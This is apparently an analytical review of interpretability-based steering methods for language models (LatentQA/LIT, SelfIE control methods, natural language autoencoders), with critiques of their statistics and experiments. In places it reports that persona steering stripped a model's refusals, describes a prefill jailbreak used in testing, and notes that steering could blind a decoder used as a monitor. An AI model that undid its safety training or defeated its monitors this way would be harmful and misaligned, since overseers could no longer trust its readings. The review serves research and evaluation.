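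A change in weights is harder to confine than a direct change to activations. Training computes the loss only on the activations of users' requests, but the LoRA stays active while the target writes its reply, so it alters the activations of every token in the reply as well. It also applies to requests unlike any in Dolly. A developer can remove the LoRA or leave it on, but has less control over where it acts than one who adjusts activations directly and can decide for each message whether to intervene.

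### Using an activation oracle in the same recipe

The recipe assumes that the decoder receives h unchanged, as LIT decoders do. In that case the gradient at the decoder's input is also the gradient for h. Activation oracles would need a further step, because they rescale h before adding it to the placeholder's vector. In the notation of *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), r is the placeholder's own vector and s is a coefficient, normally 1, that scales the added activation. The gradient for h is then

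∂L/∂h = s · (‖r‖ / ‖h‖) · (g − (g · ĥ) ĥ)

where g is the gradient at the oracle's input and ĥ is h divided by its own length. The subtraction removes the part of g that points along h, since stretching h has no effect on the loss. The ratio in front makes the gradient weaker for longer activations. For example, if h = (3, 4), g = (1, 0), and r has length 1, the gradient for h is (0.128, −0.096). Its length is 0.16, compared with 1 for g.

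The two-number example above would not work with an oracle, because its starting point, (0, 0), has no direction to preserve. Real activations are never exactly zero, so this problem doesn't arise in practice, but a developer who used an oracle in Pan and colleagues' recipe might have to choose a new learning rate.

Memory is less of a concern. The oracle and the target in that paper are the same chat model with different LoRAs, so a computer can hold one set of original weights and switch between the LoRAs. A LIT decoder also starts as a copy of the target, so it could share weights in the same way. The software must then keep the LoRAs separate. If the target's new LoRA were active while the decoder was reading, the decoder would no longer be frozen.

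### What the loss leaves out

The loss does not score any text the target model writes. In the vegan example, the loss would be just as low if the model kept suggesting beef burgers, as long as the decoder answered "Promote veganism."

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the LoRA covers the first 16 of 32 layers, and the last 16 keep their original weights. These upper layers process the altered activations of the request. As the target model writes its reply, they also process the altered activations of each new token, and their attention draws on those of the request. The reply will differ only if the upper layers respond to what the LoRA has changed.

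Steering may change the target model's replies. The decoder learned what "Like a pirate" means from the activations of models instructed to be pirates, and those models usually went on to talk like pirates. If steering makes the activations for an ordinary request resemble theirs, the upper layers, whose weights are unchanged, should process them in the same way. But activations can make the decoder give the chosen answer and still differ from an instructed model's in ways that matter to the upper layers. Only tests of the steered model's replies can show which has happened.

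The loss also has no term that protects the target's other abilities. When developers fine-tune a model, they often add a penalty for drifting away from the original. A typical version is

total loss = L + β · KL(original ‖ steered)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the steered model's next-token predictions differ from the original model's, and β sets the weight of this difference. On requests unrelated to food, such a term would penalise a vegan model for answering differently from before. Neither Pan and colleagues' paper nor Pan's dissertation describes such a penalty or mentions mixing ordinary training data into the steering stage. The Hugging Face page has the decoder's weights and settings but no steering code that might include a penalty.

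The recipe limits the damage indirectly, because the LoRA is small and leaves half of the layers unchanged, and the gradient weakens as the decoder's answers become more probable. None of these features distinguishes a change that the target statement requires from one that makes the model worse at arithmetic. If two sets of LoRA weights give the same loss, training doesn't favor either, even if one of them ruins the target's ability to write code.

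A penalty could conflict with steering, which is supposed to change the model's replies. Pan and colleagues want the persona to show in response to general requests, and a strong penalty on those same requests would work against the target statement. A developer would have to decide where the behaviour should appear and apply the penalty elsewhere, for example to arithmetic and programming problems. That requires a second set of requests and a judgement about what counts as unrelated, but still no examples of the desired behaviour.

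## How well does the method change behaviour?

The steering loss is not computed on text the target model generates, so Pan and colleagues tested separately whether a steered model behaves differently. They ran experiments on stereotypes, sentiment and personas with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeated the stereotype test on Gemma-3-4b. The results are good evidence that steering changes what the model writes, but much weaker evidence that it works better than other methods.

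Every experiment on stereotypes, sentiment and personas includes a comparison with RepE (representation engineering), which Andy Zou and colleagues, including Pan, introduced in 2023. RepE finds a direction in the activations by contrasting opposite prompts, such as "Pretend you are an unbiased person" and its biased counterpart. According to *RealControlBench* (2026), it takes the differences between paired activations and finds their leading principal component, the direction in which they vary most. One version of RepE adds a vector along this direction while the model runs, and another trains the model's weights to have roughly the same effect.

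### Reducing stereotypes

The stereotype test uses CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of paired sentences that differ by a small edit. One pair consists of the statement that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics and the same statement about people who live in mansions. The model writes nothing in this test. Instead, the researchers compute the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each sentence and report two measures:

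- The gap is the average size of the difference between the two log probabilities, whichever sentence is favoured.
- The stereotype rate is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable. The ideal is 50%.

Pan and colleagues compared LIT with four alternatives. Prompting puts "Pretend you are unbiased." before each sentence. They used the trained version of RepE. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on unbiased sentences from StereoSet, a similar dataset with 2,000 labelled sequences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data but trains the model to prefer each unbiased sentence to its biased counterpart. LIT uses only the target statements and general requests from Dolly.

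| Method | Llama: gap | Llama: stereotype rate (%) | Gemma: gap | Gemma: stereotype rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 ± 0.09 | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 5.59 ± 0.13 | 57.3 ± 1.2 |
| Prompting | 3.95 ± 0.09 | 67.9 ± 1.1 | 8.44 ± 0.21 | 50.8 ± 1.1 |
| RepE | 4.38 ± 0.10 | 61.5 ± 1.2 | 7.88 ± 0.18 | 56.9 ± 1.2 |
| SFT | 4.61 ± 0.11 | 64.5 ± 1.2 | 5.28 ± 0.12 | 58.3 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 61.7 ± 1.2 | 5.57 ± 0.12 | 51.2 ± 1.2 |
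| LIT | 3.70 ± 0.09 | 60.9 ± 1.2 | 5.07 ± 0.13 | 47.6 ± 1.2 |

On Llama, LIT has the best result on both measures, but the improvement is modest. If these are natural logarithms, a gap of 4.05 means that the model typically assigns one sentence about 57 times the probability of the other. After steering with LIT, the ratio is about 40.

The paper doesn't define the error bars, but they match one standard error. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs, and the standard error of a 64.3% rate over that many pairs is √(0.643 × 0.357 / 1508), or about 1.2 percentage points. The combined error for comparing two methods is about 0.13 for the gap and 1.7 points for the stereotype rate. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice the combined error.

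LIT reduces the gap by 0.35, which passes this test comfortably, and the stereotype rate by 3.4 points, which only just reaches the threshold. No other method passes on both measures, which supports Pan and colleagues' statement that LIT alone reduces bias significantly on both. DPO narrowly misses, and it differs from LIT by only 0.12 in the gap and 0.8 points in the rate. Those differences are well within the noise, so the test doesn't show that LIT is better than DPO. The differences that clearly exceed the noise are LIT's smaller gap compared with RepE and SFT, and its lower stereotype rate compared with prompting.

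This calculation treats the results as independent, although every method was scored on the same sentences. Analysing the changes pair by pair would be more sensitive and might show a difference between LIT and DPO. However, the error bars don't cover variation between training runs. The paper gives one result per method, and a second run of LIT with different random choices could fall above or below the threshold.

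On Gemma, LIT again has the smallest gap, clearly below DPO's but not clearly below SFT's. Its stereotype rate of 47.6% is the lowest in the table but not the closest to the ideal of 50%. It is 2.4 points away, whereas DPO is 1.2 points away and prompting 0.8. These distances are too small to rank the three methods with confidence, though all three are closer to 50% than the unsteered model. The rate should be read alongside the gap. Prompting gives a nearly ideal rate but raises the gap from 5.59 to 8.44, so the prompted model has strong preferences that point in each direction about equally often.

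LIT matched DPO without any labelled examples of bias, which is its most useful result here. The comparison with prompting is less fair, because LIT's target statements came from a detailed two-sentence instruction, while the prompting baseline used only a four-word prompt. Prompting the model with LIT's instruction would have been an obvious baseline.

### Does CrowS-Pairs measure bias?

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked random samples of 100 tests from several bias datasets for problems in what they measure and how. Only about 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample had none of these problems, or 7% when basic faults such as typos and inconsistent grammar were ignored. One pair compares bets on a Scottish and an American horse. In another, one sentence says Vince is poor and the other says he is rich, and both continue "so he had very little money".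 A competent model should assign the poor version a much higher probability, and training that closed the gap would make the model worse.

The project page for New York University's *CrowS-Pairs* dataset now warns that it may not be a good indicator of social bias. Blodgett and colleagues found similar problems in 94% of the single-sentence StereoSet tests they sampled and in all of those with a context sentence, so SFT and DPO learned from poor data. StereoSet also varies what a sentence attributes to a group, while CrowS-Pairs varies the group, so skill at one may not carry over to the other.

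Another problem is that the gap depends partly on how common the differing words are. The original CrowS-Pairs metric allows for this by scoring the rest of the sentence given the words that differ. Pan and colleagues describe a difference between the probabilities of whole sentences. On that measure, even a fair model would have a gap above zero, since "trailer parks" and "mansions" aren't equally common.

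The stereotype rate could also improve because training damaged the model. If training made the model's predictions vaguer, the probabilities of any two sentences would tend to move closer together, and the stereotype rate would probably drift towards 50%. StereoSet includes unrelated sentences to check a model's general grasp of language, but CrowS-Pairs contains only sentence pairs and has no such check. Without a separate test of ability, the smaller gap could reflect less bias, less certainty or both.

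The stereotype experiment is reasonable evidence that LIT shifts a model's probabilities at least as much as DPO does on text quite unlike its training requests, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would treat people more fairly in conversation.

### Changing the sentiment of a text

Pan and colleagues reported a sentiment experiment in the main text of their first version, in December 2024, and moved it to an appendix in the 2026 version. The model receives the opening of a passage that it usually continues with positive or negative sentiment, and has to continue it with the opposite sentiment. The researchers used 2,500 openings of each kind and sampled 25 continuations per opening.

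A classifier rated every continuation from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The researchers also measured how many distinct words and phrases each method produced, since a model could score well by repeating the same cheerful sentence. Besides prompting and RepE, they tested DExperts, which fine-tunes a positive and a negative copy of the model and uses both to adjust the target model's word probabilities as it writes.

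| Method | Score when steering positive (higher is better) | Score when steering negative (lower is better) | Distinct word pairs, positive | Distinct word pairs, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.80 | 2.69 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DExperts | 2.43 | 3.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| RepE | 3.19 | 2.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LIT | 2.83 | 2.41 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

RepE is clearly better than LIT at producing positive text. The classifier rated 37.3% of RepE's continuations as positive, compared with 23.0% for LIT and 24.5% for prompting. LIT's average of 2.83 is still on the negative side of neutral. LIT does better at producing negative text, with 50.4% of its continuations rated negative, compared with 47.0% for RepE.

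Pan and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. With 62,500 continuations for each method and direction, sampling noise is probably small, but variation between training runs might not be. More seriously, they give no scores for the unsteered model, so we can't tell how far any of the methods moved the sentiment, or whether LIT's positive steering had much effect.

DExperts scored higher when it was supposed to be negative than when it was supposed to be positive. The two fine-tuned copies may have been swapped, or DExperts may have had too little effect to overcome the openings. Either way, it was an easy baseline to beat.

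LIT has the most diverse output on nearly every measure, although it ties with RepE for distinct single words in negative text. This diversity is an advantage if the text is good, but these measures can't distinguish varied writing from incoherent writing, and the paper doesn't measure fluency for this task.

### Adopting a persona

In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of its model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every reply. Pan and colleagues steered Llama to act as if it loved the bridge and published its replies to three ordinary questions. One reply said that the sky is blue, then discussed the colour of the bridge. Another suggested spending ten dollars near the toll plaza, and the third gave a recipe for a "Golden Gate Bridge-Inspired Grilled Cheese Sandwich".

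These replies are better evidence for the basic idea than the stereotype scores are. The loss rewarded only the decoder's answers about the assistant and did not require the model to mention a bridge when someone asked for a recipe. The model's behaviour still changed along with those answers, and according to the paper, the persona was absent from the decoder's training data.

The comparison with RepE is less informative. With RepE, the model's replies to the same questions contain bridge puns and stretches of gibberish. Pan and colleagues judge the replies with LIT to be more fluent and closer to the instruction, and they found the same pattern when they steered towards Harry Potter and veganism. But they don't count how often each method succeeded or use independent raters, and the few examples they published may not be typical.

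They also switched to the training-free version of RepE, whose results depend on the strength of the added vector. A project called *The Eiffel Tower Llama* tried to make a Llama model obsessed with the tower by amplifying related features, which it found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. It reports that only a narrow range of strengths worked, which made it hard to find one that worked across prompts. RepE's gibberish may therefore come from a strength that was too high. The paper doesn't report what strength the researchers used for RepE or whether they tried others.

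Even the improved method in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* did worse than a simple prompt. Pan and colleagues did not include a prompting baseline in their persona comparison, though prompting Llama to play a bridge enthusiast would presumably work.

The veganism example shows how much else steering can change. Asked about the colour of the sky, the steered model replied "The sky is not the point!" and accused the user of not listening. It gave a recipe for vegan lasagne, but first warned that the user wouldn't like it. RepE's vegan model was less fluent but answered that the sky is usually blue. Pan and colleagues don't list the 15 decoder answers for this persona. The hostility could have come from those answers, which someone could have checked before training, or from the target model's existing associations with vegan campaigners.

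Pan and colleagues also found that steering towards harmful personas removed the model's refusals on a small set of prompts, so the method can undo safety training as well as add to it.

### Is non-linearity the reason?

Pan and colleagues suspect that LIT beats RepE on stereotypes because bias "may not be linearly represented". A linear method pushes every activation in the same direction. If the change that reduces bias depends on what else the activation contains, no single direction will suit every sentence. The decoder is a full language model, so its gradient can point in different directions for different activations.

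This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. As evidence, the paper argues that RepE increased the gap because it overshot, making the model favour the non-stereotyped sentences. Yet after RepE, Llama still preferred the stereotyped sentence in 61.5% of pairs. A uniform push away from stereotypes would reduce the average gap as long as Llama favoured the stereotyped sentence in most pairs, because more gaps would shrink than grow. RepE must therefore have affected some pairs very differently from others, and the paper doesn't examine how.

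The other baselines don't fit the explanation well either. SFT isn't restricted to a linear direction, but it increased Llama's gap more than RepE did. DPO reduced the gap without using a decoder. Non-linearity is also only one of several differences between LIT and RepE, which used different instructions and trained on different requests (RepE's came from Alpaca, another collection of instructions).

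It's also possible that LIT's effect is close to linear, because its loss allows the LoRA to learn much the same shift for every request. A researcher could test this by measuring the average change the LoRA makes to the activations and adding it to the original model's activations as a steering vector. If that worked as well as the LoRA, LIT's advantage would be that it finds a better direction. Another useful experiment would replace the decoder with a linear probe and keep the rest of the method the same.

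### Does successful steering validate the decoder?

Pan and colleagues accept that the decoder may hallucinate, since nobody has a correct description of an activation to check its output against. In the 2026 version of the paper, they argue that its success at steering indicates that it can decode a concept correctly enough to change it.

The argument is somewhat convincing. Barez and colleagues warned that probes may read information in the activations that the model doesn't use. If the decoder's answers about the bridge depended only on such information, training on those answers would be unlikely to have made the model talk about the bridge. The gradient must have reached something that affects the replies, and accuracy on reading tests can't establish that.

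A decoder can be good enough for steering and still be unreliable for reading. Steering works if the changes that make an answer more probable also produce the desired behaviour, whereas reading requires the decoder to give that answer when it is true and not when it is false. For example, a decoder that answers "Promote veganism" whenever a conversation involves vegetables would be wrong about a discussion of gardening, but training the target on its answers might well produce recipes full of vegetables. The mushroom burger in the vegan example would look like a success with either this decoder or a reliable one.

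The argument also applies only to the concepts that the researchers steered. A decoder that has learned to recognise enthusiasm for a bridge may still be wrong about deception. A list of failed attempts would help readers judge how often the decoder's gradient is useful, but the paper doesn't include one. The tests also don't address whether a target can learn to produce the right reading without the matching behaviour.

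### What the experiments leave out

The largest omission is that neither the paper nor Pan's dissertation reports how steering affects a model's general abilities, including mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. *SteeringControl* (2025) explains that even a narrow change can alter other behaviours, because models don't store behaviours such as safety, fairness and factual accuracy in separate directions. It cites earlier work in which steering a model's tendency to refuse requests made it less truthful. LIT changes half of the model's layers and has no explicit penalty for such side effects, and the reply about the sky suggests that they occur.

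Pan and colleagues also don't test whether a persona lasts through a long conversation. Each of their published persona examples is one question and one reply. Attention could help the change persist, because the LoRA alters every new token, or the effect could build up until the replies become incoherent. *AxBench* (2025) notes that earlier steering benchmarks tested only a few methods at a very small scale. It calls for tests on a wide range of concepts and longer texts, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. No LatentQA steering experiment combines all of these.

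The largest model used in the steering experiments has 8 billion parameters. Decoders were also trained for Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the decoding loss fell with size, but the steering experiments weren't repeated at that scale. Better decoding might produce a more useful gradient, but larger models might also offer more ways to lower the decoder's loss without changing behaviour as intended. There is no evidence yet on which effect would matter more in frontier systems.

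Nobody has measured how accurately the decoder reads a model after steering. An easy test would be to steer Llama to love the Golden Gate Bridge, give it the hidden personas from the earlier reading experiment, and check whether the decoder still identifies them. A drop in accuracy would mean that steering had made the decoder less useful as a monitor, even for traits the developer never meant to change.

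### Replications and later use

As of early December 2026, no independent replication of the steering results appears to have been published. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed reproduction, but it concerned LatentQA's released code and weights rather than the steering experiments in particular. Pan states in a May 2026 dissertation that LatentQA outperforms existing steering techniques, but the dissertation contains no new steering experiments. The claim is too broad, because DPO and LIT are statistically tied on Llama and RepE does better on positive sentiment. The original steering tests also leave out SelfIE as a baseline, although it can edit models as well as read them.

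Later researchers have mostly used decoders to read activations, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their activation oracles. In November 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* described using an oracle to find out whether a model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. The researchers compared the oracle's scores for the two answers and asked the question with the options in both orders, in case the oracle was biased towards the option listed last. They used the oracle only to measure the belief and did not train the model on the oracle's answers.

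Benchmarks for steering have not included the method either. *RealControlBench*, from October 2026, has eight baselines, including prompting, a linear probe and the RepE calculation described above, but none that trains a model through a decoder. Informal experiments have used an activation oracle's gradient to find steering vectors without changing the target model's weights, with inconsistent results. A proper replication would probably have to start by training a new decoder, because the one on Hugging Face doesn't match the published settings.

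## How else can a description in words be turned into a change in activations?

One way to turn a sentence into a change in a model's activations is to pass a gradient through a frozen decoder. SelfIE, which appeared earlier in the same year as the first version of LatentQA, uses readings to pick or grade activations, without passing a gradient through the model that produces them. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, include a model that turns text directly into an activation, so a developer can edit a description and calculate the corresponding change in activations.

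### Reading without a trained decoder

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a chat model's existing ability to summarise a passage. Its prompt has placeholder tokens where the passage would be, followed by the opening words of a summary. The method patches the activation being interpreted into five placeholders at layer 3, and the model then summarises that activation.

A language model that has started a sentence tends to finish it, so a reading can contain more than the activation does. If the reading is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may hold only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of a reading by how much the activation raises its probability:

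relevance = p(word | activation, earlier words) − p(word | no activation, earlier words)

A word that the model would have written anyway, given the words before it, scores close to zero.

In a test based on text adventure games, Llama-2-70B-Chat had to judge from one activation whether an object such as a door was open or closed. It was right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, roughly matching a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Smaller versions did worse, mostly because they failed to pick either option. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to pick in 27% of readings, compared with 4% for the 70-billion one. Such failures may partly explain why Pan and colleagues, whose main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, found SelfIE so much weaker than a trained decoder.

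### Training one layer towards a chosen activation

Supervised Control, one of two methods in the paper for changing a model, starts with a search. The developer reads activations from various texts until one of them, v, has a reading that matches the desired description. Training then changes a single layer so that it outputs v at a chosen token. If f is the layer and h′ stands for the activations that enter it, the loss is

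L = ‖v − f(h′)‖²

The gradient at the layer's output is 2(f(h′) − v), so each training step moves the output towards v. The method uses the reader to help choose v, but not to compute the loss. Chen and colleagues also penalise changes to the layer's output on passages from Wikipedia. Pan and colleagues' recipe has no protective term of this kind.

In one demonstration, layer 3 was trained so that an activation that had decoded to the materials for a Molotov cocktail instead decoded to "The user is asking for a drink." This took eight updates of about ten seconds each. The edited model also applied the mistaken idea to questions that depended on it only indirectly.

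This loss is stricter than the one in LIT because the layer must match all 8,192 numbers in v, including whatever v holds about the particular sentence it came from. LIT lets the activations vary as long as the decoder gives the chosen answer. But v comes from real text, so later layers should be able to process it normally.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 844 factual questions that Llama had answered correctly, using it to change each answer to a randomly chosen wrong one. They compared it with fine-tuning the last layer, RepE, and ROME (rank-one model editing), which was designed to change individual facts. All figures are percentages.

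| Method | Gives the new answer | Gives it to a paraphrased question | Answers an unrelated question correctly | Reported harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Control | 58.4 | 36.1 | 90.4 | 59.8 |
| ROME | 51.0 | 33.3 | 94.9 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.1 | 12.4 | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| RepE | 10.1 | 3.0 | 98.0 | 6.8 |

The reported means for the top two methods don't match their three scores. The harmonic mean of Supervised Control's scores is 53.7, not 59.8, and ROME's is 49.8, not 56.9. The means for fine-tuning and RepE are correct. Supervised Control still has the highest mean, but its lead on paraphrases is only 2.8 points, which is within the noise for 844 facts, though Chen and colleagues present it as better generalisation. Its lead on the original questions is probably real, as is ROME's on unrelated ones.

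ROME was also at a disadvantage because finding its target requires computing a gradient through the layers above the edit, and Chen and colleagues had the hardware to do this only for the last five of the model's 80 layers. The comparison therefore favours Supervised Control on a large model with limited hardware, but it doesn't show which method is better when both can edit any layer.

An experiment on ethical preferences is closer to steering in Pan and colleagues' sense, because its target is an idea rather than a fact. The prompt instructed Llama to treat humans as more important than aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. Chen and colleagues used one pair of activations from outside those scenarios to train layer 6 to produce an activation that read as an idea about equality. After two updates, which together took 20 seconds, the model weighed humans and aliens equally in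 96 scenarios and favoured humans in 2. When they chose the activations at random instead, the model still favoured humans in 95 scenarios and treated the two equally in 1.

The random control shows that the effect depends on which activations the developer picks, but not that the developer has to read them. An activation taken from a sentence about equality might have worked just as well without being read. Every scenario also set humans against aliens, so the result is weak evidence that the model became fairer in general.

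### Rewarding a reading

Reinforcement Control, the other method in the paper, needs no target activation. SelfIE reads the activation h that a layer produces, and an evaluator, which can be a person or a model, gives the reading a reward R. In the main experiment, Llama itself was the evaluator, and R was −1 if the reading mentioned harmful objects and +1 otherwise. The loss is

L = −R · (h · sg(h)) / ‖sg(h)‖²

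Here sg, for "stop gradient", marks a copy of h that the software treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. The copy has the same value as h, so the fraction always equals 1, and the loss is −R whatever h is. Its gradient is

∂L/∂h = −R · h / ‖h‖²

and a step with learning rate η changes h to

h · (1 + ηR / ‖h‖²)

The step multiplies h by a number. When steps are small, a good reading makes h longer and a bad one makes it shorter, but neither changes its direction. The reader and the evaluator contribute only the reward, which here is just a positive or negative sign, so the gradient contains no information about which change to h would improve the reading.

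In the earlier example, the two-number decoder's log-odds for the desired answer are h₁ + 2h₂. At h = (1, −1), the log-odds are −1, the desired answer has a probability of 0.27, and R is −1. A gradient through the decoder pushes h along (1, 2), and one step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.70. Reinforcement Control instead pushes h along (−1, 1), straight towards zero, and one step with the same learning rate raises the probability only to 0.32. Shrinking h further can bring the probability close to 0.50 but no higher. If the decoder's log-odds were 3h₂ instead, the reading would still be bad, and Reinforcement Control would take the same step.

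Reinforcement learning usually compares several outputs from a model and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from an interpretability tool, such as a probe, even if no gradient passes through the tool. In Reinforcement Control, the layer produces only one activation for each token, so there is no alternative to compare it with.

The method trains the layer's weights rather than h itself. A layer only adds to the residual stream, and each weight affects many of the numbers in h, so an update can turn h as well as shorten it. The reader still does not influence which way h turns.

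The reported results are still strong. Chen and colleagues applied eight updates to layer 15, using only the prompt "How to build molotov cocktail?" They then tested 388 requests for harmful instructions, using an attack that puts the start of a compliant reply into the prompt. The share of harmful responses fell from 89.1% to 4.4%. The edited model still gave correct answers for 95.9% of the 844 known facts, so it lost about 35.

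One possible explanation is that training only had to restore a tendency to refuse that the attack had suppressed, since the unedited Llama gave harmful responses to only 1.8% of the requests without the attack. Chen and colleagues don't report how the edited model treats harmless requests in the same wrapper, and a model that refused everything in that format would score just as well. They also don't include a run with R fixed at −1. If that run worked equally well, the readings would have contributed nothing.

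### How natural language autoencoders work

SelfIE and LatentQA turn activations into words, and each needs a further procedure to turn words back into activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of these two conversions.

The verbaliser is a copy of the target model with a fixed prompt to describe an activation. The activation is rescaled to a fixed length and replaces one token's input vector, and the verbaliser writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear transformation turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

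The objective is to make the estimate accurate. If z is an explanation that the verbaliser writes for activation h, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict an activation from its explanation. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through sampled text. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations z of the same activation h, and each gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², with some adjustments. Training makes the explanations that led to better reconstructions more likely. Reinforcement Control doesn't compare explanations in this way.

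Unlike LatentQA, this training needs no questions with known answers. But the objective doesn't require explanations to be true, or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting far from that style. The explanations still contain enough false details that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds a reward for true claims.

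The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The initial training on summaries gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

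### Steering by editing an explanation

To steer the target, the developer edits the explanation of one activation and gives both versions to the reconstructor. The difference between its two outputs is the change that the edit describes:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

The developer adds this difference to the target's activation h at the same token and layer, with a strength α:

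h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Replacing h with the new reconstruction would lose the part of h that the reconstruction misses, while adding the difference Δ keeps it. Taking the difference also cancels errors that appear in both reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then steered at the line break only. When they steered strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They estimate that steering succeeds only about half the time, and some of the results are odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house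 of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same method consistently changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

The edited text in the rhyme experiment contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply make that word more likely, whatever the model was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. Without that line the model always gives an odd number, and with it the model almost always gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the activation at the end of the code, averaged the result over five explanations, and added the vector at that token. This made odd answers much more common, with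 a larger increase than a random vector produced, and every answer was still a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) proposes a weaker reading, in which adding the vector is like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The vector would then influence the choice without necessarily representing a belief.

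The result may show even less than that, because the line of code is the model's only reason to give even numbers, and any edit that erased the information about reward would make it give odd numbers again. Deleting "reward" from the explanation, instead of changing it to "penalty", would test whether the word "penalty" had any effect of its own. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

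### Turning edits into a reusable direction

These edits affect one token in one prompt, whereas LIT changes how a model responds to every request. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tested whether explanation edits can have a more general effect. The target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering and often stops to check its work.

Vitenko took one solution to a competition problem and found 35 paragraph breaks after which the model started expressing doubt, with words such as "Wait". The last part of an NLA explanation predicts what comes next. At each break, Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed sentence about continuing the derivation, then computed the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations. The average of the 35 differences is a single direction. On new problems, the method adds this direction to the activations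 at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens of reasoning, without running the NLA.

The best evidence that the wording of an edit matters comes from a preliminary test that used single edits at low strength. Before ordinary paragraphs, the model went on to express doubt 8.8% of the time. An edit worded to predict a double-check raised this to 35.1%, while a random vector of the same length gave 6.5%. At breaks where the model had originally written "Wait", it expressed doubt again 96.5% of the time. An edit about continuing reduced this to 74.2%, while a random vector reduced it only to 94.1%.

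The averaged direction shortened the model's output by 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. A prompt asking for concise solutions shortened the output by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the gain over prompting is small. On competition problems, the direction shortened the output by 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because more of the checks there were necessary.

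Words are not always a dependable way to specify a direction. Vitenko built a second direction from the same 35 breaks, using the edit that predicts a double-check. This direction did not make the model doubt more, although subtracting the original direction did. The two directions were almost at right angles, not opposite. Paraphrasing the replacement sentence also changed the direction more than changing the source data did. Five paraphrases gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.75, where 1 means the same direction, while directions built from different solutions and breaks had similarities of at least 0.93. A developer who steers this way should try several wordings.

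Vitenko did not test whether the verbaliser is necessary. The reconstructor might produce an equally good direction from two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing. If so, a developer could steer with the reconstructor alone, without reading any activations.

### Choosing between the methods

These methods depend on their readers in different ways, and no published experiment compares them on the same model and task. LIT needs a decoder whose gradient remains useful on unfamiliar activations. Supervised Control only requires the reader to interpret v correctly, and v is an ordinary activation from ordinary text. An NLA edit needs a reconstructor whose output changes appropriately when the words change. It works best if the edit imitates the verbaliser's style, because the reconstructor was trained on the verbaliser's explanations.

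LIT is better when a developer wants a lasting change that covers many requests, and it can start from a sentence even when there is no matching activation to copy. An NLA edit is better for testing a hypothesis about a single activation. It doesn't change the target's weights, so the verbaliser is applied to the same model before and after the edit. The informal experiments with an activation oracle's gradient also kept the weights fixed, without using an NLA.

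Removing an added vector partway through a conversation does not undo its earlier effects. The text the model wrote while steered stays in the context, and later tokens still attend to the altered activations. Vitenko found that these activations had little influence. Removing them from 789 steered answers while keeping the text changed the probabilities of 99.1% of later tokens by less than a fifth.

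| Method | Where the target comes from | Do gradients cross the reader? | Do the target model's weights change? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | A question and answer in words | Yes | Yes, through a LoRA | Yes, by removing the LoRA |
| Supervised Control | An existing activation with a suitable reading | No | Yes, in the edited layer | Only with a saved copy of the layer |
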